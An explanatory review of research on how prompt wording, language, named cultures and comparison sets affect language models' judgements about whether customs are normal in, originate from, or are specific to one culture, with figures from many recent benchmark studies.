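# Limiting a language model's judgement to one culture: instructions, language and comparison with neighbouring cultures

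## What it means to limit a judgement to one culture

A large language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large body of text to answer questions in ordinary language. Many of those questions are about how people live, such as whether a guest should take off their shoes, which country a dish comes from, or whether a custom is peculiar to Japan. An answer is only useful if it holds for the culture the user meant, which is called the target culture. The cultural scope of a judgement is the line between what is counted as belonging to the target culture and what is counted as shared or foreign.

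Models do not reliably limit their judgement to one culture on their own. They learn from text about many countries, and text about neighbouring countries is often similar. In a study of recipe writing, *Can LLMs Cook Jamaican Couscous?* (2026), models attributed a dish to the wrong country in 25 to 50% of cases when the prompt named no country, and the wrong country was usually in the same region as the right one.

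Several kinds of work depend on getting the scope right. Researchers test models with benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions, and often want to know which questions call for local knowledge. For *The Masked Advantage* (2026), a study covering 14 languages, annotators had to mark each question by hand as yes, no or unsure. With thousands of questions, researchers may want to give this job to a model. People who prepare training data have to sort sentences in the same way, and *Conceptual Cultural Index* (Ohashi and Iyatomi, 2026) offers an automatic score for both purposes. Companies that run one assistant in a dozen countries also need the right scope, because the assistant should adapt its advice on funerals to each country but keep its arithmetic the same.

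### Normal there, from there, or found only there

Three questions about a practice are easy to confuse. "Is this normal in Japan?" requires a norm judgement, about how people in the culture regard the practice. "Where does it come from?" is a question of attribution, about the practice's history. "Is it specific to Japan?" is a question of specificity, about whether the practice is common in Japan and uncommon elsewhere.

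At Setsubun, the eve of spring in the old Japanese calendar, which falls in early February, people scatter roasted soybeans to drive out demons and bring in good fortune. The norm judgement is simple, since the custom is normal in Japan. Attribution is harder, because the beans seem to be a later addition to the festival. *Setsubun and Jakibarai (Warding off evil spirits)*, from Japan's National Diet Library, traces the festival to tsuina, a Chinese exorcism ritual that became a ceremony of the Japanese court and later spread to the general populace. Endō's *Setsubun*, an entry in the Encyclopedia of Shinto, dates the scattering of beans to the Muromachi period (1392–1573), several centuries after tsuina arrived from Tang China. So "China" and "Japan" are both defensible answers, depending on whether the question is about the exorcism or the beans. The origin doesn't affect the specificity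 judgement. The custom is specific to Japan today because hardly anyone in China or France scatters beans in February to drive out demons.

Brush calligraphy is also normal in Japan, where people use it to sign guest books at weddings and funerals and practise it at the New Year, but it is common across East Asia. Japanese calligraphy grew out of Chinese characters and Chinese calligraphy and then developed separately, according to Jiji Press (2026), in *"Shodo" Japanese Calligraphy Joins UNESCO Cultural Heritage List*. Jiji Press was reporting a decision on 1 December 2026 to add Japanese calligraphy to UNESCO's list of intangible heritage, which already included Chinese and Arabic calligraphy. The listing recognises a Japanese tradition, but it is not evidence that writing with a brush is specific to Japan.

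The third example is taking milk out of the refrigerator, which is normal in Japan and in most places with refrigerators. Its specificity to Japan is therefore about zero. The question of which country it belongs to has no useful answer, so a model that must name one will have to make it up. Ohashi and Iyatomi use the sentence as an example of a practice that should not get a high score, whichever countries are used for comparison.

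The origin of a practice is a poor guide to whether it is specific to one culture. An imported rite can become specific to the country that adopted it, while karaoke started in Japan and people now sing it nearly everywhere. Even careful instructions to human annotators mix origin with specificity. The guideline for *Camellia* (2025), a benchmark of cultural bias in Asian languages, defines Indian dishes as those "specific to the broad Indian culture" and adds that they should be "originally from India". Vindaloo meets the first condition but arguably fails the second, because it goes back to a Portuguese dish. Mixing the two probably does little harm in *Camellia*, where the other cultural label is "Western" and most dishes clearly belong to one or the other, but it would do much more harm if the other label were "Pakistani".

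### Specific compared with whom?

A norm judgement needs only the target culture. A judgement of specificity also needs the others, and it can change when they do.

Suppose that brush calligraphy is familiar to 80% of people in Japan, 80% in China, 60% in South Korea, and 10% in each of France, Brazil and the United States. (These figures are invented.) One simple measure of specificity, the idea behind the Conceptual Cultural Index, is how common a practice is in the target culture minus its average commonness in a chosen set of other cultures. Calligraphy scores 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7 when compared with France, Brazil and the United States, which makes it look highly specific to Japan. If China and South Korea replace France and Brazil, the average rises to 0.5 and the score drops to 0.3.

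Whether calligraphy is specific to Japan depends on which other cultures Japan is compared with, so neither number is the true one. People who ask such questions usually have a comparison in mind but don't state it. A travel writer can reasonably present calligraphy as distinctively Japanese to Brazilian readers, but this would be odd in a guidebook for Koreans, who have calligraphy too.

The milk stays near zero and the beans stay near the top under almost any comparison set. The choice of set matters more for practices that are common in both the target culture and a neighbouring culture, meaning one close enough by geography or history that the two are likely to share many practices.

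### Three ways to control the scope, and three tests

The most obvious way to limit a judgement to one culture is through instructions in the prompt. The prompt can name the culture, as in "reply from the perspective of a Japanese person", which is called cultural framing. It can also try to exclude what neighbouring cultures share, by telling the model not to count a practice as Japanese if neighbouring countries have it too.

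Another control is language. The user can write in Japanese in the hope that the model will apply the assumptions of the Japanese writing it learned from. The user can choose the instruction language, which is used to tell the model what to do, separately from the item language, which is the language of the sentence or question being judged. For example, the user can ask in English about a Japanese sentence.

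Alternatively, the user can choose a set of cultures to compare, have the model estimate how common the practice is in each, and use a formula to compare the estimates. With framing or language, the model decides where to separate one culture from others, and the user can't see how. A comparison set and formula make the criterion explicit, although the model's estimates may be wrong.

How would anyone know that a control works? Three tests are useful:

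- **Responsiveness:** the judgement moves when someone applies the control.
- **Accuracy:** it moves towards the facts about the target culture.
- **Containment:** judgements that should not change stay where they were.

Responsiveness is the easiest of these to show and proves the least. Imagine a model that scores specificity to Japan from 0 to 1 and gives the beans 0.9, calligraphy 0.8 and the milk 0.1. The user adds a sentence telling it to discount whatever Japan's neighbours also do. Ideally calligraphy falls to something like 0.3 and the other two stay put. But suppose that every score halves. Calligraphy lands at 0.4, which is about right. The beans land at 0.45, which is wrong, because no neighbour throws them. The model has become more cautious about everything, and a researcher who reported only the fall in the average score would call the instruction a success. Or suppose that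 calligraphy rises to 0.95 while the beans and the milk do not move. That control is responsive and well contained, and it has made the judgement worse. (Containment alone is no great achievement either: a control that does nothing at all passes it perfectly.)

Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Same question, different history*, put questions about 21 disputed inventions and discoveries to eleven models in twelve languages. On the invention of radio, the models named the Russian claimant, Alexander Popov, in 85% of their answers to Russian questions but in only about half of their answers in other languages, a gap of 37 percentage points. The language of the question strongly affected who got the credit, though it should not have, because the historical record is the same in every language.

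The prompt did not ask whom Russians credit with the radio, which would be a question about present opinion in Russia, although somebody who writes in Russian may want the Russian account. The failure was also milder than it may sound, because only 4.6% of answers across the whole study presented a single inventor as settled fact and left out the rivals. The language mostly affected which claimants were mentioned. Its effect also depended greatly on the claimant. The models named Bell and Newton in nearly every answer, and the rates at which they did so varied by at most two percentage points between languages, so a study confined to figures that famous would have reported excellent containment.

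### Countries as stand-ins for cultures

Accuracy requires facts about the target culture, but nearly all researchers use a country as a proxy for a culture. They do so for practical reasons: international surveys sample by country, annotators are easy to recruit by nationality, and a country's name fits easily into a prompt. Ohashi and Iyatomi use Japan to represent Japanese culture and choose their comparison cultures from G20 member countries. They acknowledge that this may miss differences between regions and generations.

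Anthropologists have long objected to treating a country as a culture. In *Hire Your Anthropologist!*, AlKhamissi, Xiao and colleagues (2026) extend the objection to language models through a critical reading of 20 cultural benchmarks. They argue that nation states are political constructions and that colonial history, migration, religion and language all cut across their borders. Some benchmarks use even cruder categories, such as SeaExam, which puts Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand under one label. AlKhamissi and colleagues would still keep the nation as one layer among several, since it is useful where regulation is at issue, for example. That seems right, but it leaves open how much a country label hides.

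In *Common to Whom?*, Madhusudan, More and colleagues (2026) built the INDICA benchmark from 611 questions about everyday life in India, such as what people most commonly give to new parents. Five people from each of five regions (North, South, East, West and Central) answered every question. A region had an agreed answer to a question if at least four of its five participants gave the same answer, and 515 questions had an agreed answer in at least one region.

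All five regions had an agreed answer on 132 of those 515 questions. The five answers matched on 52 of the 132, which is the study's headline figure of 39.4%. As a share of all 515 questions, the 52 matches are about 10%. On the other 383 questions, participants from at least one region did not agree among themselves, so there was no full set of regional answers to compare.

The five regions of India often differ substantially in their answers. New parents get jewellery in the North, bangles in the South and clothes in the East and West. Asked about games at the harvest festival, Southerners named jallikattu, a contest with bulls, while participants from Central India named kite flying. Agreement also varied widely by subject. The five regions agreed on 22.6% of the questions about traffic and transport, but on only two of the 109 questions (1.8%) about festivals and rituals.

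The exact percentages are only roughly reliable. With five participants per region, two people with unusual habits are enough to leave a region without an agreed answer. The matching rule was also strict, counting "silk" and "silk and cotton" as different answers about festive clothes. Both features make India look more divided than it is. On the other hand, the participants came from an online recruitment platform, which probably favours English-speaking Indians with internet access. A sample with more villagers might have disagreed more, and none of these limitations explains the differences over bulls and kites.

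A model that has to answer for "India" must in effect pick a region. Madhusudan and colleagues gave eight models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, 79 multiple-choice questions that named no region but had options from different regions. If the models had favoured no region, they would have chosen each region's answer about 20% of the time. They chose Central India's answer 25 to 29% of the time, and most of them chose West India's 13 to 18% of the time. So a control that moves a judgement "towards India" may be moving it towards Central and North India, and a single national answer key would not reveal this.

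Even when the question named the region, the models' free answers were fully correct in only 13 to 21% of cases. Most of the rest were partly correct, and in a check of 100 partly correct answers from Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89 simply included too much. Madhusudan and colleagues take this as a sign that the model lacks the regional detail and elaborates on a generic picture of the culture. Some of the extra material may have been true, but the scoring rule penalised it anyway.

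People within a country can disagree without dividing along geographic lines. Pothugunta and Lalor (2026), in *Carefully Considering Culture*, compared people's answers to the World Values Survey in ten countries with those of ten models, using six prompts that steered each model towards the country in question. They looked at both the typical answer and how tightly the answers clustered, measured as the share of the variation that one common pattern explains. On corruption and religion, the models' typical answer matched the human one on 80 to 100% of items. But the common pattern explained 12 to 23 percentage points more of the variation among the models than among the people, so a model can match a country's typical answer while understating how much its people disagree.

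Part of that close agreement may come from the study's design, because ten models with six prompts each are not a sample of a population. The models also showed the opposite error on happiness and well-being in the five countries with low ethnic diversity (Japan is one), where they agreed with each other much less than the people did.

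## Naming the culture in the prompt

The simplest cultural framing is a sentence that gives the model a nationality. Tao, Viberg and colleagues tested such a sentence for 107 countries and territories in *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (2023, published in *PNAS Nexus* in 2024). They asked five of OpenAI's GPT models ten questions from international values surveys, on subjects such as happiness, trust and respect for authority. Each model answered as "an average human being", and then as an average human being born and living in each country. They placed the answers on a two-dimensional map of cultural values and measured their distance from the survey results for each country's real population. Without a country name, the answers were closest to those of English-speaking and Protestant European countries. Naming the country reduced GPT-4o's average distance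 from 2.42 to 1.57 and brought its answers closer for 71% of countries. The distance for Jordan fell from 4.10 to 0.36, but for Finland, which the answers had almost matched without a country name, it rose from 0.20 to 2.43.

The average improvement is real but easy to get. A model that doesn't know which country is meant gives one set of answers, which can't be close to both Finland's and Jordan's. Any framing that moves the answers in roughly the right direction will reduce the average distance. A harder test is needed to find out whether the model can tell one society from another on a particular matter, such as whether people may eat on a bus.

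### Ninety societies and 150 everyday situations

Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026) ran a test of this kind in *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*. Their benchmark was the Global Study of Everyday Norms, in which more than 25,000 people in 90 societies rated 150 scenarios in 2023 and 2024. Each scenario pairs one of 15 behaviours, such as arguing, kissing or reading a newspaper, with one of 10 situations, such as a party. The ratings ranged from −2.5 (extremely inappropriate) to +2.5 (extremely appropriate).

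The prompt asked the model to imagine a number of people from a named society rating the scenario and to estimate their average rating. Eriksson and colleagues sent it five times for every combination of society and scenario. They started with GPT-5, then publicly registered two of their findings as predictions before testing them on GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

The study separately measures two ways a model can get cultural differences wrong. Compression shows whether the model gets the size of the differences right. For each scenario, it is the standard deviation of the model's estimates across societies divided by that of the survey averages, so a value below 1 means that the model makes societies too alike. The correlation across societies shows whether the model gets the pattern right, and is high when the societies that the model rates as more permissive really are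 more permissive.

Here is an invented example, with four societies rating the same behaviour and two imaginary models estimating the ratings:

| | Society A | Society B | Society C | Society D | Compression | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey | −1.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | | |
| Flat model | −0.3 | −0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Scrambled model | −0.5 | 1.5 | −1.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |

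The flat model ranks the societies correctly but shows almost no difference between them. The scrambled model's answers vary by exactly the right amount, but they don't indicate which societies disapprove.

The real models did poorly on both measures. Compression was 0.49 for GPT-5, 0.47 for Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and 0.43 for GPT-5.4, so the estimated differences between societies were on average less than half their measured size. The average correlation was 0.33 for Gemini, 0.27 for GPT-5, 0.24 for GPT-5.4 and 0.23 for Claude. Some of the shortfall comes from noise, because averages based on a few dozen people per society and scenario are imprecise. Correcting for noise raised compression to between 0.47 and 0.54 and the correlations to between 0.26 and 0.40.

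Together the two numbers roughly show how useful the country-specific part of an estimate is, compared with a baseline that gives every society the average rating. If compression is c and the correlation is r, the model's squared error is 1 + c² − 2rc times the baseline's, ignoring any error in the overall level. This ratio is 0.64 for the flat model, which is better than the baseline, and 2 for the scrambled model, which is worse. A model matches the baseline when its correlation is half its compression. With the study's averages, the ratio is 0.98 for both GPT models, 1.00 for Claude and 0.91 for Gemini.

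This calculation treats averages over 150 scenarios as if they described a single typical scenario, so it is weak evidence. It suggests that, for an ordinary behaviour, an estimate tailored to the named society is hardly better than one good worldwide estimate.

The models were much better at ranking behaviours within a society. Across the 150 scenarios, their estimates for a given society had an average correlation of .83 to .87 with the survey results. They underestimated the differences between societies, even though they spread their ratings within a society more widely than the participants did.

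This matters less for a norm judgement ("is this normal in Japan?"), which a model can largely answer from what is normal nearly everywhere. It matters more for a judgement of specificity, which depends entirely on how cultures differ, because the models underestimate those differences. When a society's survey rating of a behaviour differed from the worldwide average by one point, the models' estimates typically differed by only 0.26 to 0.44 points for Asian societies and 0.18 to 0.29 for Western ones.

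The weakness varied by behaviour. GPT-5's correlation across societies was .62 for kissing and .58 for flirting, but .11 for reading a newspaper and .07 for talking. All four models did better on behaviours that participants tended to call vulgar, which was one of the two registered predictions. Eriksson and colleagues suggest that people write more explicitly about cultural differences in vulgarity, so the training text contains more about them. That is plausible, although 15 behaviours are few to base a theory on. If it is right, the models are weakest on ordinary habits, which people rarely write about because everyone around them does the same.

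Errors were also smaller for more developed societies. These societies had norms closer to the worldwide average, and their ratings varied more between scenarios. Most of the gradient disappeared when Eriksson and colleagues controlled for these two differences, so it may not mainly reflect the familiar Western bias.

One weakness of the survey is that its participants were volunteers with an average age of 28, and about 70% of them were students. Still, their answers on religion and personal freedom matched those from nationally representative surveys fairly well, with correlations of .85 and .73 across societies. A better sample might change the ranking of societies on some scenarios, but it is unlikely to remove a shortfall of half.

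### Asking in other ways

Perhaps the models know more than this prompt brought out. Eriksson and colleagues tried several others.

Translating the prompt into the local language for 16 societies and 30 scenarios raised the correlations by .04 to .12 and restored between 22% and 69% of the missing variation. A larger gain in variation did not always bring a larger gain in correlation. Gemini's compression score (higher means more variation) rose from 0.47 to 0.58, and its correlation rose from .30 to .43. Claude's compression score doubled from 0.41 to 0.82, but its correlation rose only from .24 to .29, so much of its extra variation was in the wrong places.

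To separate the effect of the language from that of the society, they also asked about Brazil, China, Germany and Turkey in all four societies' languages. Using each society's own language brought the estimated differences closer to the surveyed ones in two of the four models, but neither gain exceeded its standard error.

Algeria and Saudi Arabia make a cleaner comparison, because participants in both countries answered the same Arabic questionnaire. Only the country's name in the prompt could separate the two. If a model fully captured the difference between them, its estimated difference would rise by one point for each point of surveyed difference. The actual change ranged from −0.02 to 0.10 points with English prompts and from −0.19 to 0.06 with Arabic ones, so no model captured the difference. This is a single pair of countries and at most 30 scenarios, but cultural scope is hardest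 to control in cases like this, where two countries share a language and a religion but differ in how people behave.

Rewording the question had little effect on compression, which stayed between 0.39 and 0.55 across the original prompt and two alternatives. One alternative dropped the imagined participants and simply asked how appropriate the behaviour was in the named society. The other kept the participants but used a scale from 0 to 100. The version without participants gave the most variation in all four models, so including them did not help and may have slightly reduced variation. The original prompt was also missing a space before the scenario, but adding it made no material difference.

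The prompt had asked about "people", but most of the participants were students, so for 54 societies Eriksson and colleagues asked GPT-5 about university students instead. The new estimates differed considerably from the old ones, with a correlation of only .73 across societies, but they were barely more accurate. Their correlation with real students' ratings was .30, against .28 for the general prompt. Specifying students was also unnecessary, because students and full samples gave nearly identical averages.

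The models also did badly when the prompt asked how people would have answered twenty years earlier. They got the direction of change right for 46 to 65% of scenarios, depending on the model. Guessing that every norm had loosened would have been right for 56%.

Finally, Eriksson and colleagues left the society out of the prompt. In three of the four models, the resulting ratings were closest to the model's own ratings for the United States. In Claude, Australia came first and the United States second. The default is the model's picture of the United States, which doesn't closely match what Americans told the survey. When the 90 surveyed societies were ranked by how close their survey answers were to each model's unnamed answers, the United States came between 4th and 24th.

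### Told France, nearer America

Eriksson and colleagues mostly asked for predictions about other people. Role-play, in which the model answers as a member of the culture, is at least as common in practice. *The American Ghost in the Machine* (Luther and Brown, 2025) tested role-play for six countries with eight models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4, Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek-V3.1. The prompts took the form "You are an average person from Japan answering a survey question."

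The 24 questions came from a survey by the social psychologist Geert Hofstede, which scores countries on six dimensions such as individualism and attitudes to hierarchy. For every model and country, Luther and Brown collected 50 sets of answers and calculated the six scores. They then added up the differences between these scores and the country's published ones. A smaller total means a closer match, and Luther and Brown regard anything under about 120 as at least a loose match. The figures below are averages over the eight models.

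| Country | Distance with no country named | Distance with the country named | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | 159 | 124 | −22% |
| Japan | 209 | 169 | −19% |
| China | 210 | 173 | −17% |
| United States | 128 | 112 | −13% |
| Iran | 141 | 146 | +4% |
| France | 164 | 186 | +14% |

Naming the country in the prompt improved the answers for four of the six countries, but even then only the American answers averaged under 120. Japan and China improved by a respectable percentage, but their starting scores were very poor.

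The results were strangest for France, where all eight models, when asked to answer as an average French person, gave answers closer to measured American values than to French ones, by an average of 72 points. In five of the eight, these answers were closer to American values than the answers given as an average American. Naming France did change the models' answers, but they mostly answered as a different version of a generic Westerner.

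Luther and Brown also published the distance from every set of answers to all six countries, which allows a stricter check. If naming a country limited the judgement to that country, the answers should at least be closer to it than to the other five. They were in 15 of the 48 combinations of model and country, compared with about 8 expected from random answers. GPT-5's answers as an average Iranian were closest to China, and DeepSeek-V3.1's answers as an average Chinese person were further from China than from any of the other five countries.

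Individual scores could also move in the wrong direction. Hofstede's "masculinity" dimension rises when people value recognition and promotion above pleasant colleagues and a nice place to live, and Japan's measured score is very high. Naming Japan in the prompt lowered GPT-5's score from 68 to 22.

Naming the country in the prompt reduced the total distance over the six countries for seven of the eight models. The exception was Llama 3.1, which had the lowest total before the country was named. Its total rose from 699 to 962, and its results got worse for every country except the United States.

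These distances are less reliable than they look, because one or two questions produced most of the differences in each dimension. Luther and Brown also added a constant to each dimension to centre the models' scores on 50, and a different constant would change the distances. These problems are unlikely to explain the French result, which appears in all eight models, but smaller changes such as Iran's 4% may mean nothing.

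Naming a culture can also bring out a stereotype. In *Is It Bad to Work All the Time?*, Liu, Samir and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o the plots of 80 films from China, India, Iran and the United States and asked it to write the social norms involved. Adding "As someone with a Chinese cultural background", or the equivalent for the other countries, did not significantly change how accurate or culture-specific people from those countries found the norms. GPT-4o may already have been able to identify the country from the plot. With or without the added phrase, people wrote more culture-specific norms than the model did.

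Liu and colleagues then reversed the task and asked the model to rate norms as a person from each country. Answering as a Chinese person, the model was most likely to disagree that "It is bad to work all of the time", whereas Chinese raters moderately agreed. The researchers had picked this norm by hand because its opposite is a stereotype, so it doesn't show how often such mismatches occur. It is still evidence that a judgement can move towards a stereotype of Chinese people and away from what they think, and that a researcher who measured only responsiveness would welcome the change.

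### Models as graders

Developers often use one model to grade the work of another, and on matters of taste or manners the grade depends on whose standards the grading model applies. In *Jury Duty* (2026), Lee, Sharma and colleagues tested whether naming a culture in the prompt gets a model to apply that culture's standards. They generated 626 images of food, fashion and architecture, half with American and half with mainland Chinese subjects, and paired each with a question to answer on a five-point scale. They wanted subjects such as convenience-store food, which Americans tend to associate with low quality and people in China with fresh, reliable meals.

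Five American and five Chinese raters answered the questions. Raters from the same country mostly agreed with each other. The correlation between the two groups was −0.12, so the Americans' opinions of an image did not predict the Chinese raters' opinions.

Six models then graded the images with no persona, as an American, and as a Chinese person. When the persona matched the culture in the image, the average error against raters from that culture was 0.81 points, compared with 1.09 when it did not match. Adding detail to the persona or translating the prompt made almost no difference, so nearly all of the effect came from naming the culture.

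Naming the culture in the prompt did not shift the models' ratings enough. Lee and colleagues placed the ratings on a scale from −1 (the Chinese consensus) to +1 (the American consensus). With an American persona, a model should have scored close to +1 on the Chinese images, but five of the six models scored below zero, and the best, Llama 4 Scout, reached +0.13.

Part of the problem was that the models rarely gave low marks. American raters scored 213 of the images at 2 or below, but even the most effective American persona produced marks that low only 22 to 27% of the time. A model that rarely gives low marks will agree more with the more lenient group, which on the disputed images was usually the Chinese group. Lee and colleagues had chosen many of the images because the groups disagreed about them, so the result doesn't mean that the models' marks are closer to Chinese taste in general.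 With other images, they could be closer to American taste.

Their figures also show the flattening that Eriksson and colleagues found. On average, American raters scored the American images 2.20 points higher than the Chinese ones, and Chinese raters scored them 0.85 points lower. The models scored them only 0.16 points higher. A standard remedy, showing the models five images with human ratings first, pushed their ratings of Chinese images slightly further towards the Chinese side, even when the example ratings came from Americans. The exact sizes of these effects are uncertain because there were only ten raters, all familiar with both cultures.

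A grader may also have to find the mistakes in a longer text. In *JuICE* (2026), a benchmark by researchers at KAIST, Google and Universitas Gadjah Mada, 44 people from the United States, South Korea, Indonesia and Bangladesh marked mistakes in stories, ideas and advice that models had written for their countries. An outsider would miss many of these mistakes. One story set in Bangladesh put its character in a coffee shop instead of the roadside tea stall a local reader would expect. Another used jasmine as a pleasant city smell in Indonesia, where the scent suggests funerals and ceremonies.

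The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had an F1 score of 0.51, which combines the share of its criticisms that were justified with the share of the mistakes that it found. No model found more than 48% of the mistakes that people had spotted themselves. The models were best at finding plain factual and grammatical errors, and worst at noticing when the text had left out something that any local reader would consider essential. The six best models found only 19 to 31% of these omissions.

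Explaining the types of mistake in the prompt and giving examples helped a little. The share of mistakes that the open model Gemma 4 found rose from 34% to 39%, but the share of its complaints that were justified fell from 60% to 52%. The benchmark counts a mistake only if all the human checkers agreed on it, so some of the complaints counted as unjustified may have been correct.

### The case for naming the culture anyway

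None of this is a reason to leave the name out. It costs one sentence and works with any model, whereas training a model on local data is beyond the means of most users. It also usually moves answers the right way. Eren, Michalak and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models*, repeated the experiment of Tao and colleagues on five open-weight models, meaning models that anyone can download and run. Naming the country reduced the average distance in all five. For Llama 3.3 it fell by more than half, from 2.22 to 0.97. (The language of the prompt can matter here: in *DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior* (2025), naming the country reduced the distance by 18.7% in English but only 4.9% in Chinese.)

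Even the poor results of Eriksson and colleagues look better when compared with a prompt that doesn't identify the society. A model that isn't told which society is meant must give all 90 the same rating, so its compression is zero by definition. Giving the name alone recovers almost half of the variation.

Naming a culture does very well on responsiveness, but its accuracy seems to depend on how far the target culture is from the model's default. Answers for Jordan improve greatly because the default was so wrong that even a crude shift away from Western values helps. Answers for Finland get worse because the default already fitted. They started only 0.20 away from the truth, so some loss was inevitable, but chance alone would hardly move them to 2.43. Taiwan doesn't fit this pattern, because GPT-4o's answers were already 2.40 away and naming Taiwan moved them to 3.94.

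Finland is also a failure of containment, because those answers were already right. The United States is a useful check because most models' defaults are closest to it, so naming it should change little. In the everyday norms study, naming it moved answers by an average of only 0.11 to 0.20 points on a scale five points long. In Luther and Brown's study, GPT-5 also changed little, but DeepSeek-V3.1 went from 52 points away from American values to 98 points away. Nearly all the questions in these studies concern matters on which cultures might differ, so the studies offer little evidence about whether naming a culture also changes answers that should be the same everywhere.

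Better wording can bring a model's answers closer to survey results. Eren and colleagues used software that repeatedly rewrites the instruction and keeps the versions that produce the closest match, then tested the winning instruction on countries the software had not used. The best version of this method beat the plain sentence in four of the five models. Llama 4's average distance fell from 2.01 to 0.82, but Llama 3.3's rose from 0.97 to 1.35, and results for some countries got worse even where the average improved. Tuning an instruction this way also requires survey data, which nobody has collected for most questions about a culture.

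## Changes of wording that should not matter

Rewriting the instruction had a large effect on Llama 4's answers, which casts some doubt on the experiments with named countries. If a model's answers change whenever the prompt does, part of the change that researchers attribute to a country's name may come from the new wording alone.

Researchers measure how much a model's answers depend on wording by changing the prompt without changing the meaning of the question. Asking how students in Japan, rather than people in general, regard kissing on a bus changes the question, and so does adding an instruction to discount whatever neighbouring countries also do. In both cases, the right answer may change too. But starting a list of options with "not at all important" instead of "very important" does not change how important religion is to anyone. The right answer stays the same, so a researcher can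 count a changed answer as an error without knowing which of the two was right. This is useful because facts about cultures are expensive to collect.

It can be hard to tell whether a rewording changes a question's meaning. In *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?*, Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024) had GPT-4 paraphrase questions on controversial topics. They checked 657 cases by hand and removed three paraphrases that had changed the meaning. In one pair, the first question was whether the government should provide a path to citizenship for undocumented immigrants, and the second was whether doing so is the government's responsibility. A person could easily say yes to the first and no to the second.

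### Reversed options

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, tested five models, all since replaced by newer ones: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large. They used 180 questions from international opinion surveys, each with four ordered answers and results for the same 15 countries. They reversed the options, so that 1 stood for "not at all important" instead of "very important". Separately, they told the models to reply with the full text of an option instead of its number. They asked each question three times with temperature, the setting that controls randomness, at zero, so chance explains little of the result.

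All five models changed their answers significantly. Khan and colleagues put the answers on a scale from 0 to 1 and compared the average shift with the standard deviation between countries, 0.114, which is roughly how far a typical country lies from the average of all 15. The shifts from a change of format were often larger than this.

On a four-point scale that runs from 0 to 1, one step is 0.333. To shift the average of the 180 answers by 0.114, about 34% of them (0.114 ÷ 0.333), or 62 answers, must move one step in the same direction. If answers jump from one end of the scale to the other, 21 are enough. Moves in opposite directions cancel out, so a model could change all 180 answers, half of them one step up and half one step down, without shifting the average.

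(The true shifts may be larger than the reported ones. Khan and colleagues describe their measure in words as the difference between two averages, but their formula first multiplies each average by its share of the sample. With two formats of equal size, that halves the difference, and an effect of 0.114 would then take 124 one-step moves.)

The comparison with 0.114, the standard deviation between countries, is only partly fair. If countries follow a bell curve, two picked at random differ on average by about 1.13 standard deviations, or 0.129, and using that figure raises the threshold from 62 answers to 70. A country's figure is also an average over many people and can take any value, whereas the model must pick one of four options. A model on the borderline between two options can therefore move by 0.333, nearly three times 0.114, even if the new wording affects it only very slightly.

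A more serious problem is that a change of format may affect all countries alike. Suppose that reversing the options raises every answer by 0.15 for both Japan and France. A study of which country a model resembles could then reach a different conclusion, but the estimated difference between Japan and France would not change. A judgement of specificity depends on that difference, and this part of the experiment can't show whether reformatting changes it, because the prompts named no country.

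Newer evidence suggests that the effect of order does not always cancel out so completely. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) trained models further on different mixtures of opinionated text and measured how their agreement with statements changed. Reversing the order of the options usually reversed the direction of the measured change, as one would expect if the training had partly taught the models to favour a place in the list. The answers of other instruction-tuned models in the study, which had not had this training, also depended on the order.

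### Cover letters, role-play and a missing option

Khan and colleagues also looked for preferences in models' decisions rather than in their statements about values. They had GPT-4o rewrite real cover letters for technology jobs into pairs expressing opposite values, such as individualism and collectivism, with 100 pairs for each of Hofstede's six dimensions. The five models then rated the letters, either side by side or separately, with or without giving reasons. The rating scale had four, five or six points, and the models took the role of a hiring manager, a job applicant or a career coach.

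The number of points on the scale mattered least, with effects of 0.03 to 0.09. Asking for reasons mattered most, with an effect of 0.77 on the preference for long-term over short-term orientation, though only 0.02 on attitudes to hierarchy. (Khan and colleagues calculated the effects of two-way and three-way changes differently, so the sizes are only roughly comparable.)

The change of role, which Khan and colleagues call trivial, had effects of up to 0.37. It does not seem trivial, because their hiring manager works for an organisation "focused on improvement and progress", while the applicant and the coach do not. A manager at such an organisation has a reason to like forward-looking letters, and the role had its largest effect on long-term orientation.

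The steering test is the most relevant to cultural scope. The prompt told each model to imagine being from one of the 15 countries and to convince readers that a typical person from there had chosen the answer. Khan and colleagues then measured the distance between the models' answers and people's answers. On average, it was 6.14 times the distance between the answers of people in two different countries. A prompt with worked examples, which they optimised with software using half of the questions, reduced the ratio to 1.94. On this measure, Brazilian survey results would still be a better guess at Japanese opinion than the answers of a model playing a Japanese person.

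The ratio of 6.14 is hard to reconcile with the yardstick of 0.114. If countries typically lie 0.114 from the average on each question, two of them lie about 0.16 apart (√2 × 0.114). Multiplying that by 6.14 gives 0.99, almost the full length of the scale, and answers picked at random would come closer. Perhaps the coding of the answers inflated the ratio, or perhaps 0.114 measures something else. The ratio of 1.94 is more believable, but it could arise even if the model answered like a real Japanese person, because a single choice from four options will usually lie further from a national average than another national average does.

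*On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2025) avoids this problem by asking models what percentage of people would choose each option. It scores the match with the World Values Survey from 0 to 1, where 1 is perfect. Telling GPT-5 to answer as a member of the country raised its score from 0.835 to 0.895 for China and from 0.883 to 0.913 for Germany. Aya-23, an older open model, improved slightly for China and got slightly worse for Germany. So steering by country name works better than the ratios suggest, at least for a strong model that can express disagreement within a country.

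*Utility Engineering* (2025), by Mazeika and colleagues, reported that when GPT-4o had to choose between saving lives in different countries, it appeared to value American lives less than Chinese ones, and Chinese lives less than Pakistani ones. Khan and colleagues re-examined this finding in their last experiment by asking GPT-4o to compare every pair of 11 countries. On a five-point scale with "no preference" in the middle, it chose "no preference" every time. When they used a four-point scale without that option, its answers again produced a ranking of countries.

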